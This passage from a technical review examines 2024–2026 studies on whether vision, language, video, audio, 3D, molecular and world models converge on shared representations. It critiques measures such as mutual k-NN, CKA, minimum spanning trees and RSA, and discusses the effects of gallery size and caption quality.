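Mutual k-NN and CKA differ in two ways. Mutual k-NN is local and compares only which items are related, whereas CKA is global and compares numerical similarities. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that Gröger and colleagues therefore could not tell which difference caused the split. Separating the two effects required a measure that covers the whole gallery but ignores distances.

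They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. One can build it by going through all pairs of items from the closest to the farthest and linking each pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects it. A gallery of $n$ items always ends up with $n-1$ links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common:

$$S_{\text{tree}} = \frac{|T_X \cap T_Y|}{n-1}$$

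In the earlier five-picture example, both models link dog with wolf, cat with dog, and car with bus. They differ in the link between the animals and the vehicles, which starts from the dog in the vision model and the cat in the language model. Three of the four links match, so the score is 0.75. Randomly matched trees would share $2/n$ of their links on average, which is 0.4 here but only 0.002 for 1,024 items.

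You et al. calibrated this score by shuffling and applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The overlap between trees was above chance for every pair and generally rose with model size. The score ranked the pairs in nearly the same order as mutual k-NN did, with a rank correlation of 0.968. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

The near-perfect correlation may have a simpler cause. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Two models in which many items have the same nearest neighbour will therefore share many links, even if they connect distant groups of items quite differently. You and colleagues acknowledge that individual links need not be long and that the tree captures only one kind of global structure. Comparing only the longest links in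 each tree would better test whether the overall layouts match.

Their test of distances is more informative than the small-bandwidth kernel. They kept the shared neighbours and shared links fixed, and gave each one a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X(i,j) - \log D_Y(i,j)|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the distances in the two models, each divided by that model's 90th-percentile distance to put them on a common scale. A smaller tolerance $\tau$ makes the comparison stricter. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 at a tolerance of 1, 0.39 at 0.1, and almost zero at 0.01.

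Scores must fall as the tolerance shrinks, so You et al. also checked whether larger models still scored higher than smaller ones from the same family. The table gives average rank correlations between model size and similarity.

| Tolerance | Language model size, k-NN | Language model size, tree | Vision model size, k-NN | Vision model size, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
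| 1 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 0.0001 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.36 | −0.17 |

The correlations weaken for both local neighbours and trees, which supports the view that comparing distances matters more than comparing the whole gallery. The bottom row is weak evidence, because no theory of convergence requires two models to agree on distances to within a hundredth of a percent. At a tolerance of 0.1, which still gives substantial credit to distances that differ by 10%, the trend with language model size loses more than half its strength on k-NN, while the trend with vision model size barely changes. Larger vision models therefore seem to become more similar to language models in their approximate distances as well as their neighbours.

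The disagreement about distances is also moderate. At a tolerance of 1, the k-NN scores kept 86% of their value, which suggests that the distances between shared neighbours typically differ by roughly 15 to 20%. That might still be a large difference, since distances in high-dimensional spaces often fall within a narrow range. You and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they compared cosine similarities instead of distances, and again with 143 pairs of video and language models.

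### An explanation from shared attributes

Why would models agree about neighbours more than about distances? In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) derive this pattern from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents an item by adding up vectors for its attributes. A dog's vector would be roughly the sum of a vector for "animal", one for "furry", one for "pet" and so on. They write a model's representation of an item $X$ as

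$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X) \odot M(X)\big) + \eta$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of zeros and ones that marks which attributes the item has. It depends only on the item, so it is the same for all models. The columns of $A$ are the directions a particular model uses for the attributes, and $M(X)$ lists the weight the model gives each attribute. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies $M(X)$ and $Z(X)$ entry by entry, and $\eta$ is noise from imperfect training.

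If the attribute directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the inner product of two items depends mainly on the attributes they share. Suppose each item has ten attributes, and the weights can raise or lower the similarity by up to 20%. A pair that shares eight attributes then has a similarity between 0.64 and 0.96, and a pair that shares two has a similarity between 0.16 and 0.24. Every model will place the first pair closer together than the second, but one model's similarity for a pair can be 50% higher than another's, so neighbourhoods can match while distances differ.

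The argument guarantees only coarse agreement. With seven shared attributes, the similarity lies between 0.56 and 0.84, which overlaps the range for eight. Models could therefore disagree about which of several close matches is the closest.

Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea on 30 representations of captioned photographs from the COCO dataset. For each, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrote every vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. If models share attributes but weight and arrange them differently, these features should match better than the original vectors. They usually did on mutual k-NN, especially between images and text. MAE, the vision model that aligned unusually poorly with others in 2024, largely caught up. Subtracting each model's average vector and rescaling also increased agreement for every pair, which suggests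 that part of the difference between models is a simple offset.

The noise term gives a reason to expect more agreement between better models. Models trained on more data should have less noise, and so should any model's representations of things it has seen often. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words and found higher agreement for more frequent words. The shortfall in agreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as expected if it came from ordinary sampling error. The pattern persisted when they used only single-token words or only words of one part of speech. The models in all these experiments had at most 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the results apply to much larger ones.

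They also dispute Gröger and colleagues' explanation of the width effect. Real representations are highly structured, so calculations about random noise may not apply to them. A wider model has room for more directions that are nearly perpendicular, which reduces accidental overlap between attributes and could make wide models genuinely more similar. In their data, the dictionary directions did become closer to perpendicular as width increased, but the original vectors did not.

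This is a reasonable objection to the noise formula, but it does not undermine the calibration. Shuffling keeps each model's real vectors, with all their structure, and breaks only the match between pictures and captions. The chance scores that Gröger and colleagues measured this way still rose with width. Width could both raise chance scores and have a real benefit. Such a benefit should survive calibration, and the remaining correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is compatible with one.

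The attribute model also predicts that the spanning trees of different models will agree much less on long links, which join distant groups, than on short ones. Long links connect items with few attributes in common, and for such items accidental overlaps and noise matter as much as the shared attributes. If the trees from You and colleagues turned out to match equally well on both kinds of link, shared attributes alone could not explain it.

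## Repeating the measurements with more data, newer models and better captions

The evidence that vision and language models give items similar neighbours comes mostly from galleries of about a thousand items, often the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions. In 2026, Koepke and colleagues enlarged the gallery to millions of items, tested newer language models and concluded that vision and language models share only coarse structure. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) replied in part in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* They used better captions and found that more capable language models, including newer ones, still tend to align better with vision models.

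### Galleries of a million and 15 million items

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries but searched for their neighbours among far more candidates. One gallery held a million captioned pictures from English Wikipedia, and another held 15 million from LAION-400M, a collection of web images with accompanying text. The researchers first removed near-identical pictures and repeated captions, which would have given both models easy matches.

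For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the mutual k-NN score at k = 10 fell from 0.135 in the original gallery to 0.008 in the largest one. At k = 1, which compares only the single closest item, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. With k equal to one hundredth of the gallery size, the score stayed stable as the gallery grew.

With k fixed, the measurement tests finer distinctions as the gallery grows. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 items but less than a millionth of 15 million. One query in an early version of the paper by Koepke and colleagues shows the rear of a 2004 Volvo S80. Among the original 1,024 items, the closest caption for OpenLLaMA describes a Holden station wagon, so finding any other car is enough for a match. Among a million items, the closest caption describes the front of a 2004 Volvo S80. A vision model might instead choose a different car photographed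 from behind, which is also sensible but doesn't match.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed this effect mathematically in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A query loses shared neighbours when the second model moves items across the boundary of the first model's neighbourhood. In a larger gallery this boundary is closer to the query, so smaller disagreements between the models are enough to change which items count as neighbours. The researchers conclude that the fall in the score is at least partly an effect of the gallery's size.

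But a finer scale does not have to lower the score. Shi and colleagues conjecture that the score rises towards 1 if the two models' distances agree up to local stretching, and levels off if their layouts differ by some other smooth distortion. The score falls to zero if one model separates items that the other places arbitrarily close together. The Volvo captions are an example of this last case, because swapping "front" for "rear" barely changes the text but completely changes the picture.

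Agreement between models of the same modality fell much less as the gallery grew. At k = 1, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every gallery size, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. The models in each pair are closely related, and the smaller DINOv2 model learned from the larger one. DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained with different methods, are a fairer comparison, and they agreed less than the related pairs. None of these same-modality scores fell by more than half, whereas the score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell about fiftyfold.

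Koepke and colleagues also checked several other explanations. The score still fell when they chose the best layers separately for each gallery size, and when they used larger models or models from other families. It also fell when they replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions averaging 478 words, written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, although the longer captions raised the scores overall.

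The score of 0.008 is still far above chance. Koepke and colleagues put it at about 800 times chance in the 15-million gallery, but that ratio would be correct for a gallery of one million. Ten random neighbours out of 15 million would give a score of about 0.0000007, which makes 0.008 about 12,000 times chance, compared with 14 times in the original gallery. This large ratio is weak evidence of convergence, because the chance level is tiny in a huge gallery. At k = 1, a score of 0.001 means about one match among the 1,024 queries, and most of the matches in the large galleries were near-duplicates that the filter had missed.

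In the larger gallery of a million items, better language models no longer aligned noticeably better with DINOv2 at k = 10. The trend returned at k = 10,000, which is again 1% of the gallery. The Aristotelian hypothesis of Gröger and colleagues is based on equally coarse neighbourhoods, and there is no sign that the growing agreement extends to much closer neighbours.

### Newer language models

Koepke and colleagues then returned to the original 1,024 items to test whether alignment had kept rising as language models improved. Using 19 language models from the 2024 study, they fitted a straight line that predicts a model's alignment with DINOv2 from its benchmark score. They then used the line to predict the alignment of 36 other models, most of them newer, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The test requires access to a model's internal vectors, so it leaves out the leading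 commercial systems.

They measured the quality of the predictions with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}$$

where $a_i$ is a model's alignment, $\hat{a}_i$ is the line's prediction and $\bar{a}$ is the average alignment of the models being tested. A perfect prediction gives 1. A negative value means that guessing the average for every model would have worked better than using the line.

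| Benchmark | What it tests | R² for the original models | R² for the added models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Hellaswag | Everyday situations | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge | School science | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 0.34 | −1.75 |

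Strong new models aligned less well with DINOv2 than the old lines predicted from their scores on the last four benchmarks. The failure of the ARC line is the most informative, because alignment had followed ARC scores closely among the original models. The GSM8K line already fit the original models poorly. Additional training for chat or reasoning does not explain the results, since recent models without it also departed from the lines.

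On all six benchmarks, the old trend did not continue under global measures. Koepke and colleagues calibrated these scores against shuffled captions, but Shi and colleagues caution that calibrating the best score over all layers can remove or reverse a rising trend in CKA. Mutual k-NN largely avoids this problem, so it gives stronger evidence that alignment is levelling off.

Alignment can still be rising when R² is negative. Suppose the line predicts 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 for three new models, which actually score 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17. R² is then about −54, although alignment rises with every step in capability. The plots do suggest a plateau, but DINOv2 was the only vision model tested. Koepke and colleagues found the same flattening with all four sizes they tried, but they acknowledge that a fixed vision model may limit how far alignment can rise. Improving the vision and language models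 together might give a different result.

### Several captions for one picture

The original gallery pairs each picture with one caption, but a picture can have many captions, and a caption can fit many pictures. To test how this affects the score, Koepke and colleagues used one dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt and another with 11 generated captions for each real image. In the first dataset, the score at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images for each prompt. In the second, it fell from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions for each image.

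This fall comes mostly from a flaw in the measure. An image's closest neighbours are now likely to be other images generated from the same prompt. The language model has only one vector for that prompt, so the prompt's neighbours must be other prompts. Even two models that organised the prompts identically would therefore appear to disagree. Linear CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as the number of images grew, and between 0.47 and 0.50 as the number of captions grew. The early version of the paper left open whether alignment itself had fallen, but the revised version attributes the drop to the measure.

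Combining extra captions into one vector can even raise alignment. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that averaging the vectors of several captions for the same image improved the match between vision and language models, up to about ten captions. Averaging several images for one caption also helped, with little further gain after about seven. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) found a similar improvement from using all ten available captions for each video. Each caption mentions some details and omits others, so an average describes the scene more fully. If the captions are added to the gallery separately, they can displace one another from the neighbour lists.

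### Coarse and fine structure

To find out what the models do share, Koepke and colleagues used labelled ImageNet photographs with descriptions written by Gemini. Besides CKA, they measured similarity with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. They compared the agreement between vision and language models with the agreement between pairs of vision models.

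| Comparison | Vision–language agreement as a share of vision–vision agreement |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA, all pairs of pictures | 51–58% |
| RSA, pictures within one class | 77–85% |
| RSA, averages of whole classes | about 84% |

The last figure compares a vision–language score of 0.79 with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree about broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. The table supports this only in part. If the disagreement were mainly within classes, the third row would have the lowest percentage, but it is about as high as the fourth. The second row is the outlier, even though nearly all of its pairs are pictures from different classes. One possible reason is that averaging a class removes details of individual pictures, such as background and lighting. These details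 could strongly affect the distance between a particular picture of a dog and a particular picture of a bus, even if the models agree about dogs and buses in general.

Another analysis explains why CKA gives a more favourable result than RSA. Koepke and colleagues reduced each representation to the few directions along which its vectors vary most. The RSA score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 with only three directions, but fell to 0.55 with all of them. CKA hardly changed, because these three directions carry 80% of its weight. The remaining directions contain more than noise, since they affect each model's ranking of distances and are similar across models of the same modality.

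Longer captions narrowed the gap between vision and language models, but lengthening them beyond 100 to 250 words helped little. Missing detail in the captions therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

An experiment in the April 2026 version of the paper gives a more favourable picture of fine-grained agreement. Koepke and colleagues tested DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA on a set of candidates with 49 items from each of 1,000 ImageNet classes. The closest neighbour belonged to the right class in 46.1% of cases for DINOv2 and 58.0% for OpenLLaMA, and the two models had the same closest neighbour about 11% of the time. Koepke and colleagues took this low figure as evidence that the models organise classes differently, but if both neighbours always came from the same class and were otherwise random, they would match only 2% of the time. The models therefore share some structure within classes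 too, at least when the captions are very detailed.

### Better captions

Wikipedia captions often name a subject without describing it. One caption in the original gallery gives only the scientific name and family of a sea snail. Koepke and colleagues had Gemini describe the same pictures and found that even two language models' representations match less closely on such captions than on fuller descriptions. Poor captions could therefore hide a trend that would show up with better ones.

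Herbst and colleagues tested this by measuring the alignment of 21 language models, old and new, with the vision model DINOv3. They kept the gallery at 1,024 items and k at 10 but varied the source of the pictures and captions. CC3M has short machine-written captions, while DOCCI has long, detailed ones written by people. They also had a language model shorten the DOCCI captions, aiming for one tenth of the original length in the shortest version.

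| Captions | Correlation between MMLU score and alignment |
|---|---|
| CC3M | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| DOCCI, shortest version | 0.59 |
| DOCCI, original | 0.66 |

The trend persisted with the shortened captions, so length alone does not explain why DOCCI gives a stronger correlation. Herbst and colleagues suggest that captions need to be clean and visually informative. But even the shortest captions still contain much visual detail. In the paper's example, a description of a teddy bear went from about 175 words to 35, which is closer to a fifth than a tenth, and it still mentions the bear's blue hat and red bow.

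With only 21 models, these correlations are imprecise. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.74 for the Wikipedia captions and from 0.32 to 0.85 for DOCCI. The intervals overlap widely, and the comparison is even less certain because models from the same family are not independent. DOCCI and CC3M also contain different pictures, and the pictures can matter as much as the captions. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) raised or lowered the alignment between vision and language models by selecting images according to how much vision models agree about them.

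On DOCCI, alignment also correlated with ARC scores (0.73), but not significantly with GSM8K scores. Herbst and colleagues point out that ARC and MMLU require factual knowledge, some of which pictures also convey, while GSM8K mainly tests arithmetic. Alignment may thus reflect a language model's knowledge of the things in pictures more than its overall capability.

These results are compatible with the flattening that Koepke and colleagues found. Koepke and colleagues extended a trend line from older models to other, mostly newer ones, while Herbst and colleagues calculated one correlation across all 21 models. That correlation would still be positive if weak older models had low alignment and all strong models had about the same high alignment. Repeating the DOCCI test with only recent models would show whether the trend continues among them.

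### What counts as a high score

The 2024 study left open whether its highest score, 0.16, was good or bad. On the same Wikipedia items, Herbst and colleagues found that pairs of vision models reached up to 0.538 and two language models scored around 0.5. The best possible score for two separately trained models is therefore probably nearer 0.5 than 1, and vision and language models reach about a third of that. On DOCCI and on COCO, which has short captions written by people, the best vision–language pairs scored above 0.3, more than half of the same-modality level. So some of the gap in the 2024 study came from its captions and pictures.

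Herbst and colleagues also measured the agreement between the image and text sides of three models trained on images and text together.

| Jointly trained model | Wikipedia | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| CLIP | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |

On COCO and DOCCI, the best separately trained pairs scored higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2. This is surprising because CLIP is trained to place an image near its own caption, but that does not guarantee matching neighbour lists. Long captions also put CLIP at a disadvantage. It reads at most 77 tokens at a time, so Herbst and colleagues had to split the DOCCI captions and average the pieces. The ranking stayed the same with shortened captions, which suggests that caption length was not the main reason for CLIP's lower score. The best partners for the vision models were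 text-embedding models, which are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together.

Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B scores 0.445 on DOCCI, which is considerably higher than most separately trained pairs and close to the level of two models of the same modality. It used the same captions as those pairs, so details missing from the captions can't fully explain the gap between 0.3 and 0.445.

### Where in the models the agreement lies

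Herbst and colleagues also mapped the score for every pair of layers, whereas earlier studies had reported only the highest score. Vision and language models agreed mainly in their later layers. On the Wikipedia items, the score peaked at 0.143 between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of the language model Qwen3-8B. The final layers never gave the highest score and sometimes fell far short of it. This is likely because the last layers of a language model prepare its prediction of the next token, which requires information that has little to do with the scene as a whole.

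They then compressed the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions of greatest variation. About 100 dimensions preserved most of the agreement, although the language models' original vectors had between 1,536 and 5,120. For most models, keeping 40% of the variation left alignment on the Wikipedia items unchanged or slightly improved it. Much stronger compression made alignment collapse.

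Agreement in Koepke and colleagues' RSA test was highest with three directions, whereas agreement on nearest neighbours collapsed under strong compression. A few directions can capture the broad layout of a gallery, such as the division between animals and vehicles, but picking an item's ten closest neighbours requires more detail. The collapse therefore suggests that vision and language models share more than a handful of broad categories.

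### Which level of agreement and which captions to require

Koepke and colleagues argue that models converging to a single representation must come to agree at every level of detail. They compare the models to animals that each live in their own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. Their requirement follows from the strongest form of the platonic hypothesis, in which models approach the same kernel. But models that are still converging could disagree about fine details today, so a low score in a huge gallery does not refute the hypothesis by itself. It is stronger evidence against the hypothesis that, in the million-item gallery, better language models do not clearly agree more with vision models about very close neighbours, as they should if models were converging at this level. Herbst and colleagues never used more than 1,024 items, so their results do not answer this objection.

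Fine-grained differences can also have practical consequences. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) found that a system combining a vision model with a language model can fail to recognise a concept that both models already know if the concept is missing from the paired images and text used to connect them. If the two models' representations matched closely enough, examples of other concepts should have connected this one too.

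Language models score lower with Wikipedia captions because the text leaves out visual details. Very long descriptions written by Gemini avoid this problem, but Gemini learned from both images and text, so the details it chooses may bring the text closer to how vision models organise pictures. DOCCI's human-written captions are a reasonable compromise. A stronger test would use captions of that quality in a gallery with several close matches for each picture, and compare recent language models with several different vision models.

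## Video, sound, molecules and other domains

Still pictures and captions are a favourable test case for the platonic hypothesis, because people write captions to describe what they see. Huh and colleagues expected other kinds of data to follow the same trend but allowed for two exceptions. Robotics had no standard way of representing the state of the world, partly because slow and expensive hardware limits the training data. A special-purpose system might also do its job well through shortcuts that reveal little about the wider world. Studies of video, sound, 3D shapes, molecules and simulated control tasks have found some agreement in every domain, but much less evidence that it rises as models become more capable.

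### Video and the order of events

*Dynamic Reflections* compares 121 vision and language models on 1,024 YouTube clips of about ten seconds, each captioned by ten people. With one frame and one caption per clip, the best image model reached a mutual k-NN score of about 0.21. Averaging an image model's vectors over eight frames raised the best score to about 0.22. VideoMAEv2, a video model trained without text, had the highest score with a single caption.

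Richer input helped much more. Going from one caption to ten raised scores by 60% on average, and the researchers summarised the effect of frames and captions in a formula:

$$\text{score} = S_\infty - \left(C_f\, n_f^{-\alpha} + C_c\, n_c^{-\beta}\right)$$

Here $n_f$ is the number of frames, $n_c$ is the number of captions, and $S_\infty$ is the score the pair of models would approach with unlimited input. The other constants set how much is lost with few frames or captions. With the constants fitted for the language model Gemma 2 9B, the formula gives these scores:

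| Input | VideoMAEv2 | DINOv2 (image model) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame, 1 caption | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 16 frames, 1 caption | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 16 frames, 10 captions | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The models are the same in every row, so limited input explains much of the low agreement in earlier tests. The last row is an extrapolation, since no clip had more than ten captions. If it is right, about six in ten neighbours would still differ no matter how much input the models received.

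Video models also provide some support for claim 2, that similarity rises with capability. Among those trained without text, the models that aligned better with Gemma were also better at recognising actions, estimating depth and tracking objects. The link was weak for tracking individual points, which depends on very local detail. All 143 video–text pairs that You and colleagues tested stayed above chance after calibration, so chance similarity doesn't explain the agreement between video and text models.

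A test with simple animations shows that video and language models can score high on alignment even when they disagree about which clips are most similar. In each clip, two coloured circles appear one after the other, and the caption gives the order. For a caption such as "A red circle appears after a blue circle", the language models' nearest neighbour tended to be "A blue circle appears after a red circle", which uses the same words but reverses the events. The caption with "before" that means the same as the original was farther away. Many pairs of video and language models still scored almost 1 at k = 3, because each clip has only three close relatives and mutual k-NN ignores the order within a neighbour list. The disagreement appeared only at k = 1 and k = 2. The vectors came from fairly early layers, so the language models may represent order better at other depths.

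The result was similar for real videos. When the researchers reordered the events in the captions, alignment fell only a little. It fell most for the best-aligned video models, which suggests that these models capture some of the order.

### Sound and 3D shapes

In *What Do Language Models Hear?*, an early test of sound, Ngo and Kim (2024) examined whether they could match a language model's vector for "the sound of a harmonica" to recordings of a harmonica. They trained one linear map for text and another for audio on 70 classes of sound, so that matching text and audio landed close together. They then took recordings from 30 new classes and checked whether the right label was among the three closest of 144. Guessing would succeed 2.1% of the time.

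| Audio model | How it learned | Top-3 accuracy across seven language models |
|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE | Filling in hidden parts of recordings | 6–10% |
| AudioMAE, fine-tuned | The same, then labelled sounds | 8–13% |
| PaSST | Labelled images, then labelled sounds | 15–25% |
| PANN | Labelled sounds | 4–6% |

PaSST's high scores are less impressive than they look because its training included labelled recordings from the collection used in the test, so it had already learned to separate the "new" classes. The original AudioMAE is a fairer comparison because it learned without labels. It scored three to five times better than chance.

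Larger language models nearly always beat smaller ones from the same family, but the trend did not hold across families. GloVe, a simple method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 21% with PaSST, about the same as the much larger BERT Large and T5 Large. Like stitching, a trained linear map is a looser test than comparing kernels.

*Escaping Plato's Cave* (Hadgi, Moschella and colleagues, 2025) found little agreement between text models and three 3D networks trained only on clouds of points on the surfaces of objects. The highest linear CKA score was 0.12, whereas image and text models in the 2024 study scored roughly 0.30 to 0.48. Part of this gap may come from the measure, because CKA's chance level rises with vector width and these 3D networks produce fairly narrow vectors of 512 numbers.

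The researchers then looked for a smaller part of each representation that the two had in common. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each model such that matched items have strongly correlated positions along the two:

$$\max_{w_X,\, w_Y} \; \text{corr}(X w_X,\, Y w_Y)$$

$X$ and $Y$ hold the shape and text vectors, and $w_X$ and $w_Y$ are the directions. Hadgi and colleagues used 30,000 matched shapes and captions to find 50 such pairs of directions, and discarded everything else. They then fitted a map from one reduced space to the other and used it to pair up 500 new shapes and captions. PointBERT had the highest single score of the three 3D networks, and its results were as follows:

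| Text model | Correct pairs, full vectors | Correct pairs, 50 directions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's text side | 15.8% | 30.8% |
| RoBERTa | 7.8% | 23.2% |
| BERT | 6.4% | 15.6% |

Random guessing would be right 0.2% of the time, so even the full vectors contain usable shared information. The discarded directions seem to contain mainly geometric information. With the full vectors, the closest match to a model of a computer chip was another object made of stacked squares, while the closest matches to a sheep with the reduced vectors were other animals.

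This is good evidence that the models share information but poor evidence that they converge. CCA selects whatever the two models have in common, so it can succeed even when their kernels differ greatly. Better architectures did not consistently help. PointNet, the simplest network, paired 25.2% of shapes with CLIP's captions, while the more complex SparseConv paired 21.4%. The 3D networks learned from about 800,000 shapes, which is few by the standards of image models, so training on more shapes might change these results.

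### Molecules, materials and proteins

Scientific models allow a stricter test, because different descriptions of a molecule can contain almost the same information. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters, such as CCO for ethanol, or list the position of every atom in space. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models that take strings, atomic positions, protein data or ordinary text. It used CKNNA, the hybrid of CKA and nearest neighbours, with k = 25 and 50,000 structures per dataset. Each neighbourhood therefore covered 0.05% of the dataset, compared with 1% in the 2024 caption experiment.

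Models that take strings as input represented molecules similarly to models that take atomic positions, and their alignment scores were higher than the best ones between vision and language models. The comparison is loose because the galleries and neighbourhood sizes differ, but the result makes sense. A string specifies which atoms are bonded to each other, and the molecules in this test had at most nine atoms besides hydrogen and were close to their resting shapes, so the bonds largely determined the positions. A caption rarely specifies what is in a photograph as completely.

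General language models given molecular strings aligned with the position-based models about as well as specialised string models did. When given the atomic positions as text, they produced vectors close to noise.

Models that read a protein's amino acid sequence aligned with models that read its folded structure nearly twice as strongly as the best string–position pairs did. But several of these protein models, including ESM3 and ProstT5, learned from sequences and structures together, and others learned to predict a sequence from a structure. This makes them more like CLIP than DINOv2, so their alignment is weak evidence that separately trained models converge.

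To test whether better models are more alike, Edamadaka and colleagues measured how accurately the position-based models predicted the energy of 1,000 materials. The correct values came from density functional theory, a standard approximation in quantum mechanics. The models had learned from two incompatible versions of these calculations, so the researchers first subtracted the part of each energy that a linear formula could predict from the number of atoms of each element. They then averaged the remaining errors:

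$$\text{MAE}_f = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \Delta E_{\text{true}}(x_i) - \Delta E_f(x_i) \right|$$

where $\Delta E$ is what remains of the true or predicted energy of structure $x_i$. Models with lower errors were more similar to UMA Medium, the most accurate one.

Shared training data could produce much of this trend. The test materials came from OMat24, a dataset that UMA and many of the other models had trained on. Training on OMat24 should both lower a model's error on these materials and make it more like UMA. Edamadaka and colleagues found that training data mattered more than architecture. For example, eSEN models trained on OMat24 were more similar to a different architecture trained on OMat24 than to eSEN models trained on other data.

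The trend within model families is better evidence. EquiformerV2 models also became more similar to UMA as their size and accuracy increased, even among versions trained on the same data. But each such group has only three sizes.

The models also had similar intrinsic dimensions, meaning the number of independent directions needed to describe how their vectors vary locally. This number was about 5 for the small molecules and 10 for the OMat24 materials, far smaller than the length of the vectors. The similarity is weak evidence of convergence, because representations can have the same dimension and still differ in structure, just as maps of two different cities are both two-dimensional.

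### When weak models agree

If models are converging on reality, weak models should disagree with each other because each makes its own mistakes. Weak models did disagree on the OMat24 materials, but on unfamiliar structures, almost all the models performed poorly and still represented nearly the same information.

The unfamiliar structures came from OMol25, a collection of mostly larger molecules that includes many high-energy shapes. Most of the position-based models had learned from inorganic materials instead, although UMA's training data included OMol25. Edamadaka and colleagues compared the models using information imbalance, which takes each item's nearest neighbour in one model and checks how far down the other model's list it appears:

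$$\Delta(f \to g) \approx \frac{2}{n} \left\langle r^g_{ij} \;\middle|\; r^f_{ij} = 1 \right\rangle$$

The rank $r^f_{ij}$ is 1 if item $j$ is the nearest neighbour of item $i$ in model $f$, and the angle brackets denote an average. With 50,000 structures, an average rank of 500 in model $g$ gives 0.02, while a random ranking gives about 1. The measure is calculated separately in each direction, so it can also detect when one model contains all the information in another but not the reverse. For the unfamiliar molecules, the measure was low in both directions for most pairs of models.

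Models can agree more when their representations lose information. Suppose several models encode only the size of unfamiliar molecules. They will all place molecules of similar size near each other, so they will agree almost perfectly without representing what determines the molecules' energy.

The same thing can happen to CKA. Let two models' centred kernels be $S + A$ and $S + B$, where $S$ is the part they share and $A$ and $B$ are equally large parts found in only one model. If the three parts are uncorrelated, then

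$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert S \rVert_F^2}{\lVert S \rVert_F^2 + \lVert A \rVert_F^2}$$

When $A$ is as large as $S$, the score is 0.5. If unfamiliar input makes both models lose $A$ and $B$, the score rises to 1, even though each model distinguishes less than before.

The agreement on OMol25 was also coarse. Global measures were higher than on familiar materials, but CKNNA, which compares near neighbours, was lower. The models clustered by architecture, whereas on familiar materials they had clustered by training data. Their remaining similarity therefore seems to come partly from how they process any set of atoms, rather than from anything they had learned about these molecules.

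High similarity is therefore evidence of shared knowledge only if the models also perform well on the same inputs. This is easy to check in chemistry because researchers can calculate the correct energy. Captioned pictures have no comparable correct value to calculate, and good scores on a separate benchmark do not guarantee that a model understands those pictures.

### Simulated worlds and robots

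World models, which predict how an environment will change after an action, come closest to the robotics exception. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained them on five simulated tasks, including moving through a maze, getting past a wall and pushing a block. Each world model had a fixed vision network that turned video frames into vectors $z_t$, and a small transformer, the predictor $\psi$, that learned to predict the next vector from past frames and actions $a_t$:

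$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\, \left\lVert \psi_\theta(z_{\le t},\, a_{\le t}) - z_{t+1} \right\rVert^2$$

The predictors had the same design but used seven different vision networks. Li and colleagues compared each predictor's internal vectors with those of a reference predictor, which used the smallest DINOv2 network and had the best overall planning results. Over ten passes through the training data, the MAE and SigLIP predictors became more similar to the reference on most tasks, but the ResNet predictor did not.

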